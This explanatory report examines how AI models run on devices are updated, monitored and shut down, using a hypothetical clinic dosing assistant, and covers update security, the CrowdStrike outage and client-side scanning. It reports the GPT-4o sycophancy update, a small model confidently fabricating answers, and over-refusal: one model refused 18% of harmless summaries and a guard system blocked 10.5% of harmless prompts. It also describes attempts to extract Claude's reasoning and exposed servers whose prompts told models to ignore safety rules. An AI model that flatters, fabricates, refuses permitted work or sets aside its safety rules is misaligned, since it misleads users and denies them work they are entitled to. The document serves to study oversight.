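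Outside researchers can check much of Apple's system. Apple committed to publishing the software of every production server within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner, and to providing tools for running a version of that software on a Mac. It also pays researchers who find serious flaws, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Google initially published only digests of its server software, which reveal whether a program has changed but not what it does. Google showed source code to its auditors, and in September 2026 it announced a tamper-proof public record of its server software and another independent audit. It also said that devices would be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

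Audits find real problems, but they have limits. NCC Group's consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's system and found that the timing of traffic through the relay might reveal a user's identity under particular conditions, though they considered this hard to exploit. Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users hides such patterns. The audit did not cover the phone apps or the AMD technology that protects many of the servers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that undermined the privacy of Meta's comparable system. Meta fixed them all, but they show that a sound overall design can fail in its details. Researchers have also broken the protections of some trusted processors.

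### What the operator can no longer monitor

An operator cannot investigate requests it is unable to read. Anthropic's method of comparing 30 days of prompts would not work on Apple's servers, which delete each request and cannot link two requests to the same person. An operator can still check each request individually, as Google's safety filter does. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a separate server identifies devices and limits their use, then gives them anonymous tokens for the model. Google can also collect anonymous statistics across many users.

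The operator keeps most of its other powers because the model still runs on servers it controls. It could correct a dosing error for every clinic at once, though it would probably learn of the error only from a nurse.

### What leaves the clinic

| Arrangement | What leaves the clinic | Who outside could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, ordinary retention | Every question, with any patient details in it | The host, within its own rules; a court or a thief that obtains the stored copy |
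| Hosted model, zero retention | The same | The host's systems, while they process the request |
| Private cloud processing | The same, encrypted for servers that the tablet has checked | Nobody, if the design works |
| Model on the tablet | Prescriptions sent for a safety check, and any telemetry | The regional server's operator; the vendor, for telemetry |
| Air-gapped server in the clinic | Nothing | Nobody, unless someone carries data out |

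A local model protects privacy most when nurses look up guidance or work out doses, because those questions can stay on the tablet. It helps much less with prescriptions, because the patient's identity and the chosen drug must go to the regional server wherever the model runs. With the air-gapped server, even that information isn't sent, but nobody can check a prescription against what another clinic gave the patient yesterday.

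With a hosted model, the clinic can still reduce what it reveals. A dose calculation may need a child's weight, age, allergies and kidney function, but it doesn't need a name or address, so the app could remove those details before sending the question. On a local tablet, the main concern is the stored history. Erasing it every night would leave a thief with little to read, but it would also destroy the record of the assistant's advice, which the clinic might need if a child later fell ill from a wrong dose.

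## How are models on devices updated or withdrawn?

When the clinic's vendor learns that its assistant miscalculates doses of one drug for infants, it has to replace the model on every tablet with a copy. The vendor of a hosted model has an easier job because users don't have to install anything. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. Late that night, staff removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

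OpenAI had not caught the fault in testing. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It noticed the mistake within days because it could watch how people used the model, which is much harder when the model runs offline.

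### From the vendor to the tablet

A careful vendor would update the clinic's tablets in eight steps:

1. Engineers retrain the model, and package the new weights with the prompts and filters that belong to them.
2. They test the package on infant doses and on everything else, because retraining can spoil answers that used to be right.
3. They sign the package. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key.
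4. They release the package to a small share of tablets, and widen the release in stages if nothing goes wrong.
5. Each tablet downloads the package in the background while the old model keeps working.
6. The tablet verifies the signature, the version number and the expiry date, and checks that the files match the signed description.
7. The tablet switches to the new model, ideally between two questions.
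8. It keeps the old model until the new one has started and passed a short test, so that a failed update doesn't leave the nurses without an assistant.

### Why a signature is not enough

The Update Framework, an open design from 2009 for securing software updates, is the usual reference for step 6. The framework's *Security* lists the attacks its designers had in mind, and several would work against a tablet that checked only signatures.

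Suppose an attacker controls the clinic's internet connection. A signature stops the attacker from installing their own model, unless they also control the vendor's signing keys. But the faulty model also has a valid signature, because the vendor signed it when releasing it. The attacker could save a copy and send it to the tablet after the correction, which is called a rollback attack. To prevent this, the tablet has to store the latest version number it has received and reject anything lower.

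The attacker could instead keep sending the release information that the tablet already has. In this freeze attack, all the information is genuine, so the tablet would appear up to date while the correction never arrived. The designers' principle is that "Trust should expire if it is not renewed," so the vendor signs a short statement of what is current, gives it an expiry date, and replaces it often. A tablet that receives only an expired statement can then report a problem.

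An attacker might also combine genuine files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old filter. The Update Framework divides the signing between four roles, each with its own keys, to deal with all of these attacks:

| Role | What it signs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Lets the vendor replace a stolen key |
| Targets | The size and digital fingerprint of each file | Keeps out files from anyone else |
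| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current file lists | Prevents mixtures of old and new files |
| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the current snapshot | Limits how long an attacker can hide a new release |

All four kinds of statement have version numbers and expiry dates. The vendor can require several keys to sign a statement, and should keep every key offline except the timestamp key, which an automated process uses constantly. A thief who stole only the timestamp key could not make the tablets accept a malicious model. A tablet that has been offline for a year can still get the current root keys by downloading each change in order and checking it against the previous keys.

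The expiry date does not stop the model already on a tablet. When a check fails, the framework abandons the update and reports why, and the app's designer decides what to do next. The expiry period is hard to choose because a connection blocked by an attacker looks the same as one lost in a storm. If the vendor's statement lasts one day, an ordinary two-day storm will cause a false alarm, but if it lasts 30 days, an attacker can hide a correction for up to a month. The check also needs a reliable clock, since an expired statement can look current on a tablet whose date is wrong.

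Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regularly renewed signatures by far the most controversial part of the design and notes that they address a fairly narrow threat. A storm is probably a greater risk to the clinic than a freeze attack. But the date on the signature is also useful in a storm, because the app can use it to warn a nurse that nobody has confirmed the dosing model for nine days.

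Expiry dates also create work for vendors. The Secure Boot certificates on most Windows devices, which help a PC verify its startup software, were due to expire from June 2026. Microsoft's *February 24, 2026—KB5077241 (OS Builds 26200.7922 and 26100.7922) Preview* (2026) shows that the company was replacing them months earlier. A PC that stayed offline throughout would have missed the replacements.

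The tablet can reject old versions and still keep an old model to fall back on, as in step 8, if it raises its minimum version only after the new model has passed its test. If the new model later turns out to be worse, the vendor can still go back to the old one without letting an attacker do the same. The Update Framework makes this possible by putting version numbers on the signed lists rather than on the files, so a newer list can direct tablets to older weights.

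### How phones and browsers get new models

Apple delivers its on-device model with the operating system. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the model changes when a user installs iOS 26.4, and again with iOS 27. A correction to the model therefore has to wait until Apple releases a system update and the user installs it.

Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that each installation needs Apple's approval. The device sends Apple's server a fingerprint of every component, its chip's unique number and a random number. The server signs the request only if Apple still permits that version, so Apple can prevent people from reinstalling a flawed system by no longer signing it. The chip number and random number prevent an attacker from reusing an approval on another device or at a later time. The disadvantage is that a device cannot be updated without a connection to Apple. The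 clinic could download the file once over its satellite link and store it on a Mac, but each iPad would still have to contact Apple's servers to finish the update.

Developers who build on Apple's model cannot keep their apps on a particular version of it, an Apple engineer confirms in Apple Developer Forums' *For Model Control & Metadata*. Some developers had trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise the model for one task, and each adapter worked with only one version. Apple has dropped support for adapters from version 27 of its operating systems, according to Apple Developer Forums' *Adapter Training Toolkit*. If the clinic's assistant used Apple's model, a system update could change its dosing answers even though the assistant's developer had changed nothing.

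Prompts are easier to correct than weights. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests that an app fetch its prompt from the developer's server at launch and save a copy for offline use. The clinic's vendor could use this method to tell the model not to calculate infant doses of the affected drug. The file might be only a few hundred bytes, small enough to download during a brief gap in a storm. Having the app itself block those questions would be safer, because models don't always follow instructions.

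Chrome updates its copy of Gemini Nano separately from the operating system. Google explains that Chrome checks for a new model when the browser starts, so a browser left open for weeks may be slow to find one. Switching to a new model causes no pause, although a prompt running at that moment may fail. Some features also rely on small add-on weights, and each new base model needs a new set.

Every update downloads the whole model, because the weights can differ so much between versions that computing and applying only the changes would be slow. A 4-gigabyte model takes about 53 minutes to download at 10 megabits per second, and almost four and a half hours at 2 megabits per second. Android Authority reports that Chrome also requires about 20 gigabytes of free space to download its models, far more than they occupy once installed.

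On a developers' forum, Ellis and Steiner (2025) discussed whether an app can find out which model a user has. Steiner, a member of the Chrome team, replied that users receive no notice of an update and that Chrome deliberately hides the model's version from web pages' code. A developer can look up the version on a special page in their own browser. But a web app cannot record which version produced a particular dose, and its developer cannot count how many users still have a faulty version.

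### How many tablets keep the old model

A simple formula gives an idea of how quickly a correction spreads. Suppose that a share *u* of tablets never connects again, and that each of the others has the same chance of updating every day, with an average wait of *T* days. After *t* days, the share still running the old model is:

old share = u + (1 − u) × e^(−t/T)

The second term is the share of connecting tablets that have not yet updated, and it shrinks towards zero. The first term stays the same. For a vendor with 10,000 tablets, if *u* is 3% and *T* is 7 days, the formula gives:

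| Days after release | Share on the old model | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 8,709 |
| 7 | 38.7% | 3,868 |
| 14 | 16.1% | 1,613 |
| 30 | 4.3% | 434 |
| 90 | 3.0% | 300 |

If the vendor halved the average wait to 3.5 days, the share after 30 days would fall from 4.3% to 3.0%, but even shorter waits would not bring it below 3%. Those 300 tablets may have broken radios, full storage or owners who refuse updates. A legal duty to supply updates would not get these tablets updated either.

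The tablets that never connect matter more as time passes. The 9,700 that do connect run the faulty model for a total of about 67,900 tablet-days before they update. The other 300 add 300 tablet-days every day, so their total becomes larger after about 226 days. If people still use these tablets to treat infants, phoning or visiting the clinics could prevent more harm than a faster download system.

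The slowest tablets probably take longer to update than the formula predicts, because it assumes that all connecting tablets are equally likely to update on a given day. A tablet in a city may update overnight, while one in a remote clinic may take a month. The vendor also has to estimate *u*, since a tablet that has not connected for 60 days might be in use, in storage or lost.

### Withdrawing a model

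A vendor can withdraw a model from a managed device by sending an update that deletes or disables it, but a device that never connects keeps the model. The maker of an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma usually cannot send such an update.

In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her and supported it with links to nonexistent news articles. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported on 3 November that developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and that Google said it had not intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions.

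Blackburn was not satisfied. In a letter included in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she wrote that Google acknowledged Gemma was still fully accessible to developers, who had already exported its weights and built them into hundreds of applications. She also claimed that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, but that figure may count downloads rather than people, and many people would have downloaded it more than once.

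Blackburn told Google, "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." Google could shut down Gemini and the hosted version of Gemma on its own servers. But it could not recall the Gemma weights that people had already downloaded, and those people could keep running the old model and sharing copies.

### When the update is the problem

A fast update channel can also spread a mistake. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on companies' computers and receives frequent small files describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty file for Windows and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had crashed an estimated 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*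 (2024). Airlines cancelled 5,000 flights that day, and the emergency number 911 stopped working in some parts of the US.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file type that was defined with 21 input values when the program on the computer supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because earlier files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list. Because part of the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this crashed the whole computer. The tool that checked new files was also written for 21 values, so it approved the file. Signature checks would not have stopped the file because it came from CrowdStrike.

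CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files did not go through those stages. A CrowdStrike executive told Techstrong IT, a technology news site, that the company had been sending 10 to 12 updates a day, most of them to all customers at the same time.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, including any that were offline during those 78 minutes, but it did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's program loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted, often before they could download the corrected file. Some recovered after repeated restarts. For many of the rest, as Microsoft's *KB5042421* explains, somebody had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file by hand.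 Encrypted machines could also require a recovery key. Microsoft released a USB tool to automate part of the work, but a person still had to plug it in. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and now releases the small files in stages too. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can schedule these files or stay on a chosen version, and that the software can detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to safe mode. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It is also building a way for security products to run outside the kernel, though CrowdStrike maintains that effective protection still needs kernel access.

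Another addition, Quick Machine Recovery, lets a Windows computer that cannot start download a repair from Microsoft. Microsoft turned it on by default for home users, but administrators have to enable it on companies' managed machines. It also needs a network connection, so it would not help the clinic in a storm, and a tablet there would depend on the old model it had kept.

A staged release works best against obvious faults, such as crashes. If the clinic's vendor sent a faulty model that crashed tablets to 1% of its 10,000 devices, it would probably find out after breaking 100 of them. A wrong dose is harder to notice. If each tablet gets one question a month about the affected drug for an infant, those 100 tablets will get about three such questions on the first day, and the nurses may not spot the error in any of them. Slow releases can miss faults in ordinary software too. Microsoft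 attributed its large outage of November 2026 partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

Staging also delays urgent repairs. AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that organisations feel pressure to fix them before attackers exploit them. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that US Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to fix flaws for the run of outages in November, saying that organisations sometimes apply several updates at once. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own outage, and the government found no sign that the failures were connected.

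The clinic's vendor faces the same pressure once it has confirmed the dosing error. While it tests a new model on 1% of tablets, the other 99% keep running the old one. It could reasonably send every tablet a small file that blocks infant doses of the affected drug, then release the new weights in stages. But CrowdStrike's faulty update was also a small file, so the vendor should test the block on a few tablets first, even if that takes an extra hour.

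## How can misuse and errors be detected when a model runs offline?

The clinic's vendor can correct a dosing error only after someone notices it. A hosted provider is more likely to notice, because questions from every clinic reach the same servers. Suppose the assistant suggests a wrong dose of one drug for infants, and a nurse in each of 40 clinics rejects the suggestion in the same week. Each nurse has seen only one odd answer and may not report it. A host that records rejections would have 40 for the same drug. If the model runs on the clinics' tablets, that evidence stays on 40 separate tablets.

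### What a host can see

Misuse can be hard to recognise from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay once they used up a message quota. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says no single exchange revealed the deception.

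A host can also notice repeated attempts at misuse. One AI developer, which Anthropic does not name, sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to extract the model's private reasoning. Such reasoning is useful for training a rival model. Most of the tricks failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Someone with a local model could run 12,000 such experiments without leaving any trace outside the device.

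Attackers often spread their requests over many accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic therefore uses metadata to trace accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

A host can use what it learns from one case of misuse to improve detection for all its users. Anthropic updated its classifiers after analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A new version of a hosted classifier can protect every user on the day it is ready. If the new version had to reach the 10,000 tablets in the earlier example, about 39% of them would still lack it after a week.

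Anthropic's report covers only the cases the company caught, so it doesn't show how many were missed. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee detection. When some researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, Anthropic's biological classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical work. It also wants to know who the user is and to store a record of requests, which is part of its case for keeping data for 30 days.

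### Servers that no provider monitors

Nobody has a comparable view of the models that people run themselves. The best count of the visible ones comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys that The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 different machines in 130 countries on which Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, was open to the public internet.

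That total is cumulative, and far fewer machines were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the machines only once, while about 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. But the scan could not find models that were behind a firewall, had no connection, or ran on other software. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how many local models exist.

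Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to others. The clinic would need a change like this to run a model on a back-room computer and connect the tablets over Wi-Fi. If its firewall then let in outside traffic, strangers could use the model at the clinic's expense. Nearly half of the machines in the study also advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software, so an intruder might do more than generate text. At least 201 machines used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

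A cloud company can disconnect a misused server that it rents out. But many of the exposed machines were on home or small-business connections, and the researchers could not classify the network for 16 to 19% of the exposed machines, depending on the method. SentinelLABS points out that a security team may see activity on such a machine without being able to find out who is responsible for it.

### Can a user spot a wrong answer?

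If nobody is monitoring a local model, its user is the main safeguard against errors. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested how well this safeguard could work for the on-device model Apple offers app developers. In their August 2026 audit, they ran this general-purpose model, which has roughly 3 billion weights, on an ordinary laptop. Apple's published results cover task-specific versions that outside developers can't use.

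The researchers asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that does not exist. The model correctly challenged the premise or declined to answer for 31% of them. For the other 69%, it made something up and, when asked, rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. On 150 comparable questions that did have answers, it declined less than 1% of the time.

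On a different task, Apple's model was too cautious, refusing to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18%). Apple's more permissive setting made no difference. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, refused none. But when Apple's model did write a summary, it kept to the source text more often than the others did.

The model's stated confidence was almost useless as a warning. On factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100, whether the answers were right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues then checked whether anything else in an answer might alert the user. They measured 15 visible features, including length, readability and hedging words, in 3,019 confident answers, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, a classifier trained on these features would pick out the wrong one 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

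The paper also claims that errors by Apple's model are harder to spot than those of the other models, but it reports a slightly lower score for Google's Gemma, 0.54. The problem may therefore be common among small models.

The features describe how an answer looks, not whether it makes sense. An experienced nurse might recognise a tenfold overdose however fluently the model presented it, but Pandey and colleagues' result is more worrying for a nurse who is using the assistant because the drug is unfamiliar. They ran no study with users, so they cannot say how often people would be fooled.

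### Asking the same question five times

Pandey and colleagues found a fairly effective fix that needs no access to the model's internals. The app asks the question five times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and compares the answers. If they agree well enough, the app shows the answer. Otherwise it declines to answer, or passes the question to a person or a better model. The idea is that a model's answers tend to vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the answer.

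On 76 of the false-premise questions, this reduced confident inventions from 75% to 3%. (The starting figure differs from the 69% above because it covers fewer questions.) A test on 103 factual questions gives a better idea of the cost:

| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five attempts, compared | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The share of correct answers among those shown rose from 43% to 83%, but the app answered only 28% of the questions. It withheld 54 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. A developer can loosen the threshold to show more answers, but the app will then also show more errors.

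Five attempts also take about five times as much computation, which drains the battery and delays the answer, although a device can save some time by running them together. The clinic could use the method only for questions about doses. Comparing five answers scored 0.79 on mathematics problems and 0.75 on factual questions. Signals that need less computation worked less well. The best of them, the length of the answer, scored 0.68 on the mathematics problems and close to chance on the factual questions.

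Comparing repeated answers does not help when the model is consistently wrong. If the assistant has learned an incorrect infant dose, it may give the same dose five times and pass the test. The hypothetical fault at the clinic could easily be of this kind.

The numbers also warrant caution because the researchers did not record which version of Apple's model they tested, so the one now on people's devices may behave differently. The rival models ran on remote servers, which could have affected the comparison, and the researchers tried the repair at only one setting.

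### Guards, logs and statistics

The vendor can add several other partial substitutes for a host's monitoring, which differ in how quickly they work and how much they disclose.

| Method | What it can catch | How soon | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Harmful requests and some bad answers, one at a time | Before the user sees the answer | Nothing |
| Log uploaded later | Anything the software recorded, including repeated attempts | After the device reconnects and someone examines the log | The whole record, or just a fingerprint of it |
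| Statistics with added noise | Problems that affect many devices | After enough devices have reported, perhaps a week or more | One deliberately unreliable answer from each device |

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built and measured a system of local guards around an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. An input check, which includes a small guard model from Meta, decides whether to accept a request. The system then classifies the request by type and searches stored documents for relevant passages. After the model answers, an output check looks for harmful content, compares several versions of the answer for consistency, and checks whether the retrieved passages support it.

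On a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the system with guards blocked 88% of the harmful prompts and 10.5% of the harmless ones. Without guards, the model refused 69% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. If the guards blocked harmless questions at the same rate in the clinic, where nurses ask 20 questions a day, they would block about two legitimate questions daily. The rate may well be different for medical questions.

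The results also depend heavily on the test. The guarded model gave unsafe answers to one of 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, compared with 63 for the unguarded model. The system correctly handled 83% of a more varied set of 600 cases that the researchers assembled. It did best on questions likely to make a model invent facts (97%) and worst on judging whether answers were harmful (70%).

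When Zhou and colleagues withheld the retrieved passages from the output check, its accuracy fell from 96% to 69.5%. In the clinic, an output check with the relevant page of the dosing guideline could catch some errors that a general filter would miss. But SAFESHIELD uses the same small model to write an answer and to judge whether the passages support it, so the model might make the same mistake twice. Ordinary software that compares each dose with a fixed table of safe limits would probably be more reliable.

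SAFESHIELD treats each request separately, so it would not detect that 300 requests were variations of the same forbidden prompt. An app could count blocked requests and lock itself after ten, but an attacker with a second copy could practise on that copy until something worked. An owner who controls the device can also remove a local guard.

#### Logs that reveal tampering

SAFESHIELD keeps a record of each check, with the rule it applied, the evidence it used and the outcome. After a dosing error, the record could show whether the system failed to find the guideline or found it but did not follow it. Zhou and colleagues do not describe a way to prevent someone from changing the records afterwards.

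A common technique for detecting such changes is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. Each time the tablet adds a record, it calculates:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new record)

Suppose a tablet running the model keeps a log in which each record's fingerprint depends on the one before it. The tablet sends its latest fingerprint to the vendor on Monday, then loses its connection until Thursday. If someone alters one of Sunday's records, the chain will no longer match the fingerprint the vendor holds. But someone who controls the tablet could rewrite Tuesday's records and recalculate the rest of the chain, because the vendor has no later fingerprint to compare. A trusted execution environment on the tablet could make this harder by numbering and signing each record immediately,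 but the log would still omit anything the software does not record.

If the tablet uploads the whole log on Thursday, the vendor gets much of what a host would have seen, up to three days late. It can look for repeated attempts at misuse on one tablet or similar errors on several. But it also gets the patients' details, and the clinic may have chosen a local model to protect those. The clinic could instead keep the log, encrypted, and send only the fingerprints. If a child later fell ill, the clinic could hand over the records and prove that nobody had altered them since the tablet sent the fingerprint. The vendor would then have good evidence about a known incident but would not discover new ones by itself.

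#### Statistics with added noise

To discover that many clinics have the same problem, the vendor doesn't need to know which clinics they are. Each week, every tablet could answer one question: did a nurse reject a suggested infant dose of this drug? To protect the clinic, the tablet gives the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" from any one tablet is then weak evidence, because it could easily be false. But the vendor knows how often tablets lie, so it can estimate the true share across all of them:

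estimated share = (share that answered yes − 0.25) / 0.5

If nurses normally reject such a dose on 2% of tablets, about 26% of tablets will answer yes. If a faulty model raises the true share to 6%, about 28% will. With 10,000 tablets, the estimate of the true share typically has a random error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the vendor would probably notice the 4-point rise. With 100 tablets, the error is about 9 points, which would hide the rise. The method would therefore be of little use in the first stage of a cautious release, when only 1% of the vendor's 10,000 tablets have the new model.

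Privacy also weakens if a tablet answers the same question every week with fresh noise, because the noise averages out over time. The vendor must also choose its questions in advance. A count of rejected doses would miss an error that no nurse noticed, or misuse that nobody had expected. Tablets that never connect would not appear in the statistics.

### The dispute over scanning people's devices

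A guard model can block a request without telling anyone, but the same kind of software could also report the user. Security researchers and governments have argued for years about client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device searches messages or files for prohibited material and reports what it finds. The software can search messages before the device encrypts them or after the device decrypts them. Most of the argument is about images of child sexual abuse, but an AI assistant that reported its user's requests would raise many of the same questions.

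Apple proposed a system of this kind in August 2021. It would have compared photos that users were backing up to iCloud with fingerprints of known abuse images. The design used cryptography to avoid revealing other photos, and users could have avoided the scan by turning off the backup. Supporters of client-side scanning say it leaves encryption in place while helping police investigate serious crimes.

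Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) rejected client-side scanning altogether in *Bugs in our Pockets*. The 14 security experts accepted that Apple had used some of the best people in the field, but found no design that would substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people at undue risk. One of their main objections is that scanning would be easy to extend. A government could add lawful material it disliked to the list of prohibited images, and users could not check what the list contained. A software update could extend the search from photos to text. They also note that client-side scanning works against the user, unlike antivirus programs, which scan devices to protect the user.

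They also argue that scanning would work poorly against determined criminals, who could alter images to avoid a match. Most devices have security flaws, so criminals, hostile states or an abusive partner might take over the scanner. Apple later abandoned its plan.

Supporters of scanning put more weight on what happens to children when nobody looks for the material. According to the Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), a law on voluntary scanning by messaging and email companies, such scanning helps identify and rescue victims, limit the spread of images and investigate offenders. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern when an earlier version of the law was about to lapse. More than 245 children's rights organisations signed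 a letter about the lapse, according to Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026).

These statements concern detection in general, which companies mostly do on their servers. They are good reasons to want some form of detection, but they don't show that scanning on devices would work as well. A company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers, because only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so those devices are the obvious place to search such messages if they are to be searched at all.

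Error rates are another point of disagreement. In December 2026, 629 scientists and other experts urged the EU to reject indiscriminate scanning. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that they think nobody can currently detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. Even at 1%, a service that scanned 100 million innocent messages a day would flag a million of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of known abuse images, dismisses such technical objections as misconceptions. It also says that searching only individual suspects' messages would be a mistake, given the scale of the abuse.

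The EU's temporary permission for voluntary scanning lapsed in early April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it. A new version took effect on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028. *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes mass scanning, explains that Parliament added protection for end-to-end encrypted messages, including against client-side scanning. EU governments accepted this for the temporary law but reserved their position on a permanent one, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

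The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* reports that Denmark stopped pushing for mandatory scanning in autumn 2025 and steered governments towards a voluntary system. Parliament wants compulsory searches, but only of suspects' messages. On 1 December 2026, a leak revealed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary system. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Talks resumed on 2 December without a deal, and negotiators plan to finish on 8 December.

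## Can a system be shut down when it is out of contact?

Suppose the clinic's vendor confirms the error in infant doses and decides to stop the model on all 10,000 tablets until it has a correction. The order can reach connected tablets within seconds, but it can't reach tablets at a clinic that a storm has cut off. The vendor can stop those tablets only if it decided before the storm what a tablet should do when it receives nothing.

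### Why a missing message is ambiguous

A short argument shows that no such rule can be perfect. It has three premises:

1. A stop order can reach the tablet only as a message over the network.
2. The network can lose messages, for any length of time.
3. The tablet's behaviour depends only on the messages it has received, its stored data and its clock.

Suppose the link fails at noon. The vendor may be satisfied with the model and send nothing, or it may send a stop order at 12:05 that never arrives. At one o'clock the tablet has the same messages, stored data and clock reading in either case, so it must do the same thing. If it keeps running, it may be running after the vendor ordered it to stop, but if it stops, the nurses may lose a good assistant for no reason.

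A tablet that is out of contact cannot tell whether the vendor has sent an order to stop. Better software would not change this, because it would have the same information. If the tablet chose at random, it would be equally likely to stop whether or not the vendor had sent an order. The vendor's server could send an "all clear" every minute, but if one did not arrive, the tablet could not tell whether the vendor had withheld it or the network had lost it. The vendor also cannot tell whether an order worked if the tablet does not confirm it. The tablet may never have received the order, or it may have stopped and the network may have lost its reply.

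*Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proves that if a network may lose messages, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability for data that several computers can read and change. The data is consistent, in the paper's strict sense, if a read that begins after a change is complete always returns the new value or a later one. The service is available if every request to a working computer eventually gets a response.

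The proof divides the computers into two groups and assumes that the network loses every message between them. Someone changes the data in one group, and availability requires that change to finish. Someone then reads the data in the other group. The computers there have received exactly what they would have received without the change, so they return the old value, which breaks consistency. Giving every computer a clock does not help, because the read could come after a long quiet period, and the clocks would show the same elapsed time with or without the change.

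The theorem applies to the clinic if we treat the data as a single word on the vendor's server, either "run" or "stop". The vendor gives an order by changing the word, and the tablet reads the word before answering a question. A tablet that has lost contact with the server cannot both answer every question and always act on the current word.

However, Gilbert and Lynch's definition of consistency is stricter than the vendor needs. It rules out using an old value even for a moment, whereas the vendor might accept a tablet that stops a day late. The theorem sets no minimum for that delay. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a compromise in which computers may return old data while the network is losing messages but must catch up within a fixed time once messages get through again. The vendor needs a time limit that starts when it decides to stop the model, but this one starts when the link returns,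 so a tablet could stay offline for a year and run the faulty model throughout.

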